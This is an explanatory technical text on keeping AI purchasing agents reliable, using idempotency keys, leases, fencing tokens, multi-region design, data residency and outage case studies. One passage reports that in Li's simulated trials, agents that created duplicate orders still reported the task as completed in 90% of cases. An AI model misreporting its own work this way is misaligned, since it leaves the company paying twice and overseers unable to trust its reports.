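Replay reproduces the model's answer only if the harness returns the recorded one, because a new call may produce a different answer. For each position in its response, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the provider's software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can often set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, as Zheng and colleagues note, rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic can lead to different text on different runs. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the text after it may then change too.

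A purchasing agent that restarts and repeats its model and tool calls might choose another supplier, or split the order into two boxes of ten. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response so that a replay can reuse them.

Different wording can also defeat the usual protection against duplicates, which relies on recognising a repeated request. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent made a bank transfer under a model-generated reference number. After a restore, the model generated a new number, and the simulated bank treated the repeat as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test used one model and a simulated bank, so it can't show how often real agents pay twice. With any model, though, a random reference number will differ on every attempt unless the harness saves it.

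### At most once and at least once

Under at-least-once execution, a system repeats a step until an attempt succeeds, so the step may run more than once. Under at-most-once execution, it never repeats a step that might already have run, so the step may not run at all. The company wants its lamp order to go through exactly once. The harness can't guarantee this alone, because it receives no reply whether the order or the reply was lost.

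AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes for running a step. By default, the software sends a record that the step is starting and runs the step immediately. If a crash interrupts the step, the software runs it again. In at-most-once mode, the software waits for confirmation that the record is stored before running the step, and after a crash it reports the step as interrupted. A separate retry setting can still repeat the step, so a developer who wants to charge a customer at most once must also turn off retries.

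A better solution is to make repetition harmless. An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing further. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, while ordering twenty lamps is not. An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the payment company's interface saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key, without a second charge. If the amount or another detail has changed, Stripe returns an error instead.

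Idempotency keys have to survive the crash. AWS advises developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, because otherwise the replay creates a new key and the server handles the retry as a new request. Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which a retry with the old key can cause a second payment.

### One order becomes two

Suppose that the purchasing agent doesn't use keys, and its harness logs an order only after the supplier replies.

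1. At 10:00 the agent orders twenty lamps at $36 each.
2. The supplier accepts the order, charges the company $720 and sends back an order number.
3. The connection drops before the number arrives, and the harness crashes.
4. At 10:02 a new harness reads the session log. The last entry is the search that found the lamps.
5. The harness sends this history to the model, which returns another call to "place order".
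6. The price is still under $40, so the harness's check passes. The supplier accepts the second order, and the company has paid $1,440 for forty lamps.

Restoring a snapshot from 9:59 or starting again would lead to the same result. To prevent this, the harness should write the order to the log, with a new idempotency key, before sending it. After the restart, the harness resends the logged order with the same key instead of calling the model for a new one. The supplier's server recognises the key and returns the original order number. If the harness called the model again, the model might pick a different supplier, whose server has no record of the key.

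Many services don't accept keys, but the agent can still check the supplier's list of orders before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well this works by running nine models through 25,930 trials with simulated services for billing, email and similar work. Li told the agents to perform every action exactly once, and introduced faults such as lost replies. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models repeated the request in 0.5% of trials, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

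The leading models did much worse when checking couldn't reveal the answer. They created a duplicate in 56% of trials when the first request was still on its way. The duplicate rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because no error alerted the agent.

Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose the lamp order has timed out and is either lost or still on its way. Until it arrives, the supplier's list looks the same in both cases. To be sure of getting the lamps if the order was lost, the agent must reorder within some time *T*. Let λ be the delay before a new order appears in the list. If the original order takes longer than *T* + λ to arrive, the agent will already have reordered, and the company will get both orders.

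Waiting works if the company knows the longest time an order can take, Δ. The agent can then wait Δ + λ after sending the order, check the list and reorder safely if nothing is there. When requests in Li's trials always took 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a two-minute maximum completed 99% of tasks exactly once. When requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait achieved only 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes. When software attached a key to every request, agents reached 94% in a minute and a half.

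Offering keys was the most effective change overall. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of trials with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. Software that silently repeated failed requests before the error reached the model cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

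The services and faults were artificial, so these rates don't show how often duplicates happen in practice. The test was also easier than a crash in one respect, because Li's agents hadn't restarted and still had a record of the attempt and a reason to check. The new harness at 10:02 has neither, which is why logging the order before sending it is so important.

### Reconciling records after an outage

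An outage can leave many purchases in this uncertain state at once. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a restored connection doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* (2026) argues that the cloud provider can determine when its service is working again, but only the customer can determine which work was completed and when agents may resume. After the Microsoft outage of November 2026, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over a weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks.

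No AI agent caused that outage, and the article's main example is hypothetical. A hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies, and the connection drops before the supplier's reply arrives. An employee phones the supplier and learns that the order has already shipped, but the agent's saved state still lists it as awaiting confirmation. When the connection returns, the agent could place the order again, even though the original spending approval may have lapsed. The article therefore recommends that agents compare their records with the supplier's before they act, and that a person approve any consequential purchase.

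The office-supplies company can automate much of this. The harness can list every order without a recorded result and resend those that have a key less than 24 hours old. Stripe advises against retrying older payments with either the old key or a new one. The company should look up the payment instead, which is easier if it attached its own order reference at the start. Orders that still have no match go to an employee.

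The agent's own report is not a reliable substitute for the supplier's records. In 90% of Li's trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up the result, and usually asked a human operator instead. In trials with a completed or delayed request, they created duplicates 13% of the time, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves.

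If 400 orders have no match and an employee needs 15 minutes to check each one, the company needs 100 hours of work before its agents can resume fully. For desk lamps, a few days' delay is probably cheaper than hundreds of returns, but for a hospital that is running out of dressings, a late delivery may do much more harm than a duplicate. Waiting makes sense when the probability that the first order succeeded, multiplied by the harm from a duplicate, exceeds the harm from the delay.

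Eurasia Review suggests that agents keep reading records and preparing drafts while their power to spend is suspended, rather than retrying blindly or halting completely. Its demand for human approval seems too strict where a valid key exists, because the supplier's server can settle the question in seconds. Without a key, waiting for approval at least makes checking more reliable, since fewer requests are likely to be in transit a day after a timeout than a minute after. The company also has to make sure that the old copy of the agent has stopped and isn't still placing orders from somewhere the company can't reach.

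## Running one agent across several regions

A company with copies of its purchasing agent in two regions has to keep them from both doing the same job, even when they can't contact each other. People use "distributed" for at least five arrangements, and some of them avoid this problem because only one copy ever places orders.

### What "distributed" can mean

| Arrangement | What exists in several places | Copies that may place orders at the same time |
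|---|---|---|
| Sending model requests to other regions | The model | One |
| Keeping a standby copy | The agent's software and settings | One, provided the first has really stopped |
| Running several active copies | The harness and the session database | Two or more |
| Assigning users to regions | A separate agent for each group of users | One for each group |
| Using several providers | The model, the rented machines or both | One or more |

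Sending model requests to other regions changes the agent least. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes how Amazon's Bedrock service can pass a request to whichever region in the same geography has spare capacity. A request that starts in Northern Virginia may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. The prompt and answer may move between regions, but AWS stores data only in the region where the request started. The harness and session log also stay in Northern Virginia, so if that region fails, the agent fails too. The feature also stops working properly if the company's security rules block even one of the destination regions.

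A standby copy that takes over when the first region fails may lack much of the original agent's memory. Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's platform for hosting agents, has no built-in disaster recovery in its standard setup, and Microsoft doesn't support running active copies in several regions. Instead, a company using the service prepares an empty account in a second region. After an outage begins, it recreates each project there and redeploys the agents from its own source code, which Microsoft estimates takes at least 30 minutes per project. The new agents have new IDs and no access to earlier conversations. A database that accepts writes in both regions wouldn't help, because the service stores data under an identifier unique to each project, and the recreated project has a new one.

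When the first region recovers, the original agent resumes where it stopped, and the company deletes the standby project with everything in it. If the agent handles purchasing, the standby would start without a record of lamps the original had just ordered, and the original would later resume without a record of what the standby had bought. The company therefore needs a record of purchases outside the service.

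With several active copies, the harness runs and accepts work in both regions. The copies need shared records, which a company could keep in DynamoDB, an Amazon database. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* explains that by default each region accepts changes immediately and sends them to the others, typically within a second. DynamoDB also has a slower "strong consistency" mode, in which a confirmed change is immediately readable from every region. The choice of mode matters a great deal when the copies share a budget.

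A company can also assign each user to one region to shorten response times or comply with a law. Amazon opened its agent platform in Brazil for both reasons, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now available in the South America (São Paulo)* (2026). If the company's Brazilian office uses an agent in São Paulo and its German office uses one in Frankfurt, these are two separate agents running the same software. They need coordination only if they share something, such as a budget.

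Software can be available worldwide while each agent runs in a single place. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle of a Container* gives the example of a user in Bariloche, Argentina, who starts a named container, which runs in Buenos Aires. When a user in San Diego asks for the same container, Cloudflare sends the request to Buenos Aires. If the container has gone to sleep by then, Cloudflare will probably restart it in North America with a fresh disk.

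Using several providers, the last of the five arrangements, is the only one that always adds another owner. Companies can get Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so an agent could switch suppliers during an outage, but its regional settings may not carry over. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting that controls where the model runs for each request, but on Bedrock and Google Cloud this depends on the web address or routing profile the company uses.

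### The limits of data residency

Data residency means keeping data within a chosen country or region. Running the model there and storing the data there are separate promises, and a provider may offer only one of them. Anthropic has a setting for each. Companies that buy directly from Anthropic can have the model run either in the United States or anywhere, but their data can be stored only in the United States. Restricting where the model runs to the United States costs 10% more on recent models. A European company that needs its prompts to stay in Europe would need another route to Claude, such as a European routing profile on Bedrock.

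OpenAI can store data in ten regions but promises to run models locally in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a company chooses Japan, OpenAI will store its content there but may process it elsewhere. Some models have data residency in fewer regions. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has it only in the United States and Europe.

AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers not to rely on the geographic prefix in a profile's name, because the possible destinations can differ with the region where the request starts. Customers should instead look up the full list of destinations for each starting region. According to AWS, that list never changes for a geographic profile, but a global profile gains destinations as Amazon adds regions.

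Even strict settings don't cover all data. OpenAI's settings exclude billing details, usage statistics and other account data. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may still check users' identities and route their requests outside the region. For agents, tools are a larger gap. Anthropic notes that when Claude works with a connected service such as Slack, that service processes the data on its own infrastructure, wherever that is. The purchasing agent has to give the supplier a name and a delivery address, and no setting at the model provider controls where the supplier keeps them.

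Residency rules also restrict the company's choice of a second region. If the law requires purchase records to stay in Germany, a standby in Virginia is no use, however reliable it is.

### The CAP theorem

When two regions lose contact, neither can see the other's latest changes. The CAP theorem describes what this makes impossible. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2000, and two years later Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version. The letters stand for three properties:

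- Consistency means that the system behaves as if one machine handled every request, one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must return that value or a later one.
- Availability means that every working machine that receives a request eventually responds. The definition sets no time limit.
- Partition tolerance means that the other guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

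Gilbert and Lynch first considered an asynchronous network, in which machines have no clocks and a message can take any length of time. They proved that no algorithm for a readable and writable piece of data can guarantee both consistency and availability in every fair run, including runs with lost messages. (A run is fair, roughly, if no working part has to wait forever for its turn.)

The proof is short, and the purchasing agent can illustrate it. Suppose the company's machines are in Ireland and Virginia, and the shared record of its spending stands at $0.

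1. The network starts losing every message between the two regions.
2. The copy in Ireland changes the record to $720. The machines there have to respond, because the system is available, so the write finishes.
3. The copy in Virginia then reads the record. The machines there also have to respond.
4. Virginia has received nothing from Ireland. Its machines are in exactly the position they would be in if nobody had written anything, so they return $0.
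5. Consistency requires $720, since the read started after the write finished. The system therefore can't have both properties.

*The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington course notes, calls "pick any two" a common misinterpretation. A company with machines in two regions can't opt out of partitions, so it can only choose what its agent will do during one.

Marketing uses the same words more loosely. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025) promises applications that are "always available" and always read the latest data from any region. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by the AWS engineers Perianayagam and Kumar, a write in this mode needs a quorum, meaning agreement from enough of the regions. If one link breaks, traffic can go through a third region, but a region that loses contact with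 both of the others can't get a quorum and has to refuse the write. Users may be able to turn to another region, but the theorem still applies because its definition of availability requires the isolated region to respond too.

### Why silence doesn't prove a failure

Suppose the agent's copy in Virginia has received no messages from the copy in Ireland for a minute. The Irish copy may have crashed, it may be buying lamps while the connection is down, or it may have sent a message that hasn't arrived yet. The Virginia copy can't tell which from the lack of messages alone.

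Gilbert and Lynch used this point to prove a stronger result. On a network without clocks, an available system can't guarantee consistency even in runs where every message arrives, because it must eventually respond and can't tell whether a missing message is lost or late.

Clocks help if the company knows the longest time a message can take, *t*<sub>msg</sub>, and the longest time the other machine needs to handle it, *t*<sub>local</sub>. A request and its reply then take at most 2*t*<sub>msg</sub> + *t*<sub>local</sub>. With limits of 200 and 100 milliseconds, a machine that gets no reply within half a second can treat a message as lost. It can then return the last value it has, which may be out of date. The theorem still holds on such a network, because detecting a lost message doesn't reveal what it contained.

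Real networks rarely guarantee a limit on how long a message can be delayed. Kleppmann (2016), a researcher in distributed systems, calls timeouts "just a guess that something is wrong" and cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. It is harder to guess whether an agent has failed, because a healthy one may wait a long time for its model to respond.

### A $10,000 limit in two regions

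Suppose the company's agent has copies in Ireland and Virginia that share a budget of $10,000 a month. The connection between the regions fails on the first of the month, before either copy has bought anything.

If both copies keep buying, each may spend the full $10,000, for a total of $20,000. If the company has already spent *s* dollars when *n* copies start buying separately, the total can reach *s* + *n*(10,000 − *s*). With $6,000 already spent and two copies, the total can reach $14,000, so a partition late in the month causes less overspending.

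If only the Virginia copy of the agent buys while the connection is down, the limit holds, but the Irish office can't order anything until the connection returns. The Virginia copy also needs a record of every purchase the Ireland copy made before the break. In DynamoDB's default mode, the record of a purchase made in the last second before the break may not have reached Virginia.

The company could instead give each copy a fixed $5,000. Both can then keep working, and the total can't exceed $10,000. But a copy may refuse a purchase the company can afford. Suppose Ireland has spent $4,900 and Virginia $1,000. Ireland has to refuse a $720 order for lamps, even though it would bring the total to only $6,620. Neither copy can place an order above $5,000. This doesn't get around the CAP theorem, because one shared account would have allowed the lamp order.

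The copies can adjust their shares while they are in contact. The Virginia copy first lowers its own allowance by $2,000 and then tells the Ireland copy to add the same amount. If the message gets lost, the money sits unused for a while, but the copies can't spend it twice. A company that can tolerate some overspending might give each copy $7,000, which caps the total at $14,000 and leads to fewer refusals.

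Fixed shares seem the best choice for office supplies, because a refused order can go to an employee and the copies don't have to coordinate during an outage.

Two copies of an agent that share a budget can record the wrong total even without an outage. Suppose both read a total of $0. In the same second, the copy in Ireland buys $720 of lamps, the copy in Virginia buys $1,500 of chairs, and each writes its own amount as the new total. In its default mode, DynamoDB keeps the change with the latest timestamp, a rule called "last writer wins". If Virginia's change is the later one, the record shows $1,500, though the company has spent $2,220. Recording each purchase as a separate entry and adding them up fixes the record, but both copies could still approve purchases before seeing each other's entries.

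In the strong mode, a write fails if another region is already changing the same item, and AWS says the program can try again. The harness should read the new total before retrying, because resending "$1,500" would erase Ireland's purchase. It should also record the spending before it sends the order, for the same reason that it should log an order first.

### Choosing the active copy by majority vote

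If the company wants the whole budget available to whichever copy is active, it needs a rule for which copy waits. The copies can't settle this themselves after losing contact, since each may treat the other as failed. Two voters aren't enough either, because a majority of two is two, so any break between them would stop both.

The usual solution is to add a third voter in another region. It runs no agent and only votes, much like the "witness" that DynamoDB can use in its strong mode. A copy may place orders only if at least two of the three voters vote for it.

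1. Ireland, Virginia and the witness all vote for the Irish copy, which starts buying.
2. Ireland loses contact with the other two regions.
3. Virginia and the witness vote for the Virginian copy in a new round. It has two votes of three and becomes active.
4. The Irish copy can now count on only its own region's vote, so it can't win another round.

This works because any two majorities of the same group overlap. With three voters, any two groups of two must share a member, and that member won't vote for both copies in the same round. But if all three regions lose contact with one another, no copy can win a vote and the agent stops buying.

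Voters also have to remember their votes. Kleppmann shows how this can fail in Redlock, a locking method for the database Redis. In his example, there are five voters, A to E, whose votes expire after a set time. One program gets the votes of A, B and C. Then C's clock jumps forward, so its vote expires too early, and a second program gets the votes of C, D and E. Both programs now have a majority. The same could happen if C crashed before saving its vote and then restarted.

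Kleppmann recommends established voting algorithms such as Raft and Paxos, which may slow down when clocks and networks are unreliable but don't make a wrong decision. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and goes by antirez online, disagreed and defended Redlock's safety in practice (antirez, 2016).

### Leases

The Irish copy doesn't learn from the vote that it has been replaced, and it may have no connection through which to find out. The voters can solve most of this problem by giving the winner a lease, a permission that lapses at a set time unless the holder renews it.

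*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced leases for computers that keep temporary copies of files from a server. A computer might receive a ten-second lease on a program file. During those ten seconds, it can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, so a lost connection can't block the change indefinitely.

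For the purchasing agent, the voters could issue 30-second leases. The Irish copy renews its lease every few seconds while the connection works. After a break it stops ordering when the lease expires, and the voters give Virginia a lease only after that. (A company can use the same expiry to stop an agent on purpose.)

The holder has to stop slightly before its lease expires. By Gray and Cheriton's formula, its safe working time is the full term minus the time the lease took to arrive and an allowance for differences between clocks. If a 30-second lease takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the allowance is one second, the Irish copy has 28.8 seconds. Short leases allow a faster takeover but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, even ten-second leases cut the checking traffic by 90% compared with no leases.

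Leases depend on reasonably accurate clocks. If Ireland's clock runs too slowly, the Irish copy will keep buying after its lease has expired by the voters' clocks. If it runs too fast, the copy will stop buying early, which only wastes time.

Kubernetes uses leases to choose a leader among copies of a program. By default in Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), a leader gives up after 10 seconds without a successful renewal, and the other copies wait 15 seconds before taking over. This ratio tolerates one clock running about one and a half times as fast as another. But according to the documentation, the method does not guarantee a single acting leader, so a company that relies on it to stop two purchasing agents from acting at once needs another safeguard.

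### Fencing tokens

Even with an accurate clock, the Irish harness can write after its lease expires if it is paused. An overloaded machine may pause it for a minute, or a host may suspend it to save memory. When the harness resumes, it continues from the next instruction as if no time had passed. Checking the lease immediately before each write doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write.

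The solution is to have the database do the checking. Each new lease comes with a fencing token, a number that goes up every time. Kleppmann illustrates this with tokens 33 and 34, which would work as follows for the shared budget:

1. The Irish copy receives a lease with token 33.
2. Its machine pauses the harness just before it records $720 of spending.
3. The lease expires, and the Virginian copy receives a new one with token 34.
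4. The Virginian copy records a purchase and includes its token. The database stores 34 as the highest number it has received.
5. The Irish harness resumes and sends its $720 entry with token 33. The database rejects it, because 33 is lower than 34.

The Virginian copy should register token 34 before it reads the budget. Until then the database still accepts token 33, so the Irish copy could change the total after the Virginian copy has read it. Fencing also protects against an agent restored from an old memory snapshot, since its token will be out of date.

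Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, a programming tutorial, combines majority votes, leases and tokens, each of which covers a gap in the others. The votes produce one current leaseholder, the lease lets another copy take over from one that has stopped responding, and the token blocks a former holder that keeps acting after losing its lease. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, both sides in the dispute over Redlock agreed that tokens give a stronger guarantee where the protected resource supports them.

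### When the supplier doesn't check the token

The supplier's order form probably has no field for a token. Suppose the Irish copy records the $720, logs the lamp order and then pauses just before sending it. Virginia takes over with token 34, finds an order with no recorded result and sends it. A minute later the Irish copy resumes and sends the order too. The supplier can't tell that one sender is out of date, so it accepts both orders, and the company gets forty lamps. The company's database can reject the Irish copy's later writes, but the order has already gone through.

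All of a system's components have to take part in the locking protocol, according to Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, but a supplier's website generally won't.

If both copies use the idempotency key from the log, a supplier that accepts keys can recognise the second lamp order as a duplicate. But if the Irish copy resumes and orders something new, that order has a new key, so the supplier will accept it even though that copy should no longer be buying anything.

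The company can check tokens in the proxy that attaches the payment credential. The agent can't pay without that credential, so the proxy can block any order whose token is out of date. If each region has its own proxy, the Irish one won't receive token 34 during a partition. It therefore has to confirm with a majority of the voters that 33 is still current, and refuse the payment if it can't reach a majority.

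The one remaining gap is an order that leaves the proxy while token 33 is valid but hasn't reached the supplier when Virginia takes over. The proxy can't call it back, so Virginia has to treat it like any other order that has timed out.

A $10,000 limit on the payment card would at least protect the budget, because the card issuer keeps one balance for both copies. It wouldn't stop the second order of lamps if the company still had $720 to spend.

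## Reliability and shared causes of failure

A second copy of the purchasing agent improves reliability only to the extent that the two copies fail at different times. The usual formulas for estimating the benefit are simple, but they assume that failures are independent, and several large outages in 2025 and 2026 violated that assumption.

### Availability and correctness

Availability, as engineers measure it, is the share of time in which a service works:

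availability = time working ÷ (time working + time down)

A service with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 44 hours. Availability in the CAP theorem is a different concept and doesn't measure how often machines break.

The percentage doesn't measure how long each outage lasts. Forty-four hours of downtime could be a single outage of nearly two days or more than 500 outages of five minutes. If the model service is down for five minutes, the purchasing agent's harness can keep retrying and the lamps will probably still arrive on the same day, but after two days employees will be ordering by hand.

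An agent can be available and still make mistakes, such as ordering floor lamps instead of desk lamps. Wrong answers can do more damage than missing ones, because other software accepts them. During an outage in October 2025, the AWS Support Center switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed, but the system returned invalid data instead of failing. As a result, the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

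### Calculating an agent's availability

Suppose that an agent needs several parts at once and that they fail independently. The agent works only when every part works, so its availability is the product of theirs:

*A* = *A*<sub>1</sub> × *A*<sub>2</sub> × … × *A*<sub>n</sub>

If the parts are substitutes, any one of them is enough, and the agent stops only when they are all down together:

*A* = 1 − (1 − *A*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *A*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *A*<sub>n</sub>)

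For the purchasing agent, assume illustrative availabilities of 99.5% for the model service, 99.9% for the harness, 99.95% for the session database and 99.9% for the payment service. Their product is about 99.25%, so the agent is down for about 66 hours a year, even though no part is down for more than 44. Adding the parts' downtime percentages (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.75%) gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in your head.

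| Setup | Availability | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of each part | 99.25% | 66 |
| A second harness | 99.35% | 57 |
| A second region with its own harness and database | 99.40% | 53 |
| A second model provider | 99.75% | 22 |
| A second region and a second model provider | 99.90% | 9 |

A second, independent harness almost eliminates harness failures but cuts downtime by only about nine hours, because the model service causes most of the downtime. A second region cuts it by 13 hours. A second model provider cuts it by about 43, and the company might not need to rent more machines to use one. In the last row, nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the payment service.

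The table assumes that switching is instant and always works. A standby that takes half an hour to set up, as Microsoft estimates for each project on its agent service, does not help in a shorter outage. The substitute also needs enough spare capacity. If two regions each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other would have to run at 120%.

An agent makes many calls per task, so brief faults affect a larger share of tasks than of calls. If each model call has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, a purchase that takes 15 calls has a 93% chance of finishing without an error. A retry fixes most of these errors if the harness can repeat the call safely.

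### When copies fail together

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent copies. Suppose two copies of an agent are each down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's downtime has a cause that disables both. Let *u* be the fraction of time each copy is down and β the shared part of that downtime. The fraction of time when both are down is then

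β*u* + ((1 − β)*u*)²

With *u* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both copies are down for a fraction 0.0001008 of the time, or 53 minutes a year. That is about 100 times as long as if failures were independent, even though 90% of each copy's downtime has causes that don't affect the other. When one copy is down, the chance that the other is down too is about one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for independent failures.

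Adding a third copy would prevent less than half a minute of downtime a year, since the shared causes would disable it too. Making each copy more reliable in other ways would help just as little, so the company has to reduce the shared causes.

Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous when relying on a spare, but fairly harmless when multiplying the availabilities of parts that the agent needs all at once. If the harness, database and payment service failed only while the model service was already down, the agent would lose 44 hours a year. If no two failures overlapped, it would lose 66 hours.

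A company can rarely measure β for its own agent, because the agent may run for years without a shared failure. Cloud providers' incident reports are more informative, since they explain how particular failures spread.

### AWS in October 2025

AWS's region in Northern Virginia had problems for about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces them to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, makes plans that assign traffic to machines. Three others, the Enactors, put those plans into effect. AWS runs the Enactors independently in three zones so that the work continues if one fails. On 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

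1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then fell far behind in applying it.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's regional address. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan that had just come into force, which left the address empty. None of the Enactors could repair it, so engineers had to.

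Fencing tokens are meant to close this gap between a check and a write. Having three Enactors protected AWS against a crash but also made the collision possible.

DynamoDB was unreachable through its regional address for almost three hours, and other AWS services that depended on it failed too. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. But AWS's launch system keeps a lease on each physical machine, and many leases expired during the outage. Until those leases were renewed, the system couldn't process changes to the servers on those machines. There were so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system. Customers had trouble launching servers until the next afternoon, and trouble with containers lasted slightly longer.

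A purchasing agent's harness in Virginia might have kept running throughout. But if the agent's session log was in DynamoDB, it couldn't have opened new connections to the log for almost three hours, and for much of the day it couldn't have counted on getting a new sandbox.

A second region would have helped, because copies of DynamoDB tables in other regions kept working. But changes took longer to copy to and from Virginia, so a harness taking over in another region might have lacked records of the latest purchases and repeated one.

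Some faults crossed regional boundaries. Redshift, an Amazon service for analysing data, looked up certain users through Virginia, so those users couldn't run queries in any region. Some customers also couldn't sign in to AWS's management console outside Virginia for about an hour and a half. If the company relied on an employee to sign in and start the standby, that employee might have had to wait. Eurasia Review warns of a similar problem, in which an agent, its backup and its manual override all rely on the same identity service. The standby is safer if it is already running and can take over without anyone signing in.

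### AWS's Middle East sites in 2026

On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an AWS data centre there and started a fire. The fire department cut off both the main power and the generators, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media. Customers reported outages in two zones of the UAE region. AWS later said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain, which is a separate AWS region (Fortune, 2026). Water from the firefighting also damaged some equipment.

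The distance between AWS's zones protects against a single fire or flood, but an attacker with several drones can hit several buildings in a region at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy to this simultaneous damage.

The effects lasted much longer than those of a software fault. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* cites an estimate on AWS's status page that repairs to both regions would take months. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks after the first strikes, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres.

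Whether a second region would have helped depended on where it was. If a company had copies in the UAE and Bahrain, the same conflict disrupted both. A copy in Frankfurt would have been out of reach of these attacks, but a company that had to keep its records in the UAE might not have been allowed to use it. A standby meant to cover a few hours would also have had to serve as the main system for months.

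Ordinary power failures usually have a smaller reach. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region and disrupted services for about six hours. In February, a transformer failed at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that the generators started, but a control system failed to switch the load to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Engineers restored full power in three and a half hours, but full recovery took more than 20 hours. That Microsoft region has no separate zones, so only a copy in another region would have been unaffected.

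### Microsoft on 12 and 13 November 2026

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 disrupted email around the world for almost 24 hours. It began in the gateway, the servers that handle connections to Exchange Online (Microsoft's email service) and other products. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix containing a hidden bug on these servers. The bug made processes wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested the fix on older ones, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*.

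Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the bug: servers providing about 14% of capacity were offline, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateway, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the offline servers to an unrelated issue, while the final one attributes them to planned maintenance.

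Microsoft's software then spread the failure by automatically moving traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which became overloaded in turn. With 14% of servers gone, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* gives that figure for the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, a summary of the final report, gives it for North America only.

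Using a second region would not have solved the problem. Microsoft had installed the same faulty code worldwide, and the barriers between regions failed to contain the overload. Restarting servers did not help for long, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back.

Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered earlier because they could move to a second Microsoft gateway system with a different design. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that Exchange Online couldn't move "for scale reasons". An earlier switch in the opposite direction had helped trigger the outage by moving Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateway. A backup that also does other work can pass its own load on to the system it is supposed to protect. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateway's capacity into separate parts, make its failure zones smaller and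 change how Teams traffic responds to failures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*.

The outage also affected AI agents through their tools. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports errors in the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365. If the purchasing agent received its requests by email, neither a second region nor a second model provider would have kept it working, because every copy would have needed the same mailbox.

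### Outage records of model services

Users are reporting more trouble with AI services. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days on which problem reports for an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. These counts don't measure availability, since a short fault that prompts many reports is included and a long one at night might not be. User growth may also have raised the later count.

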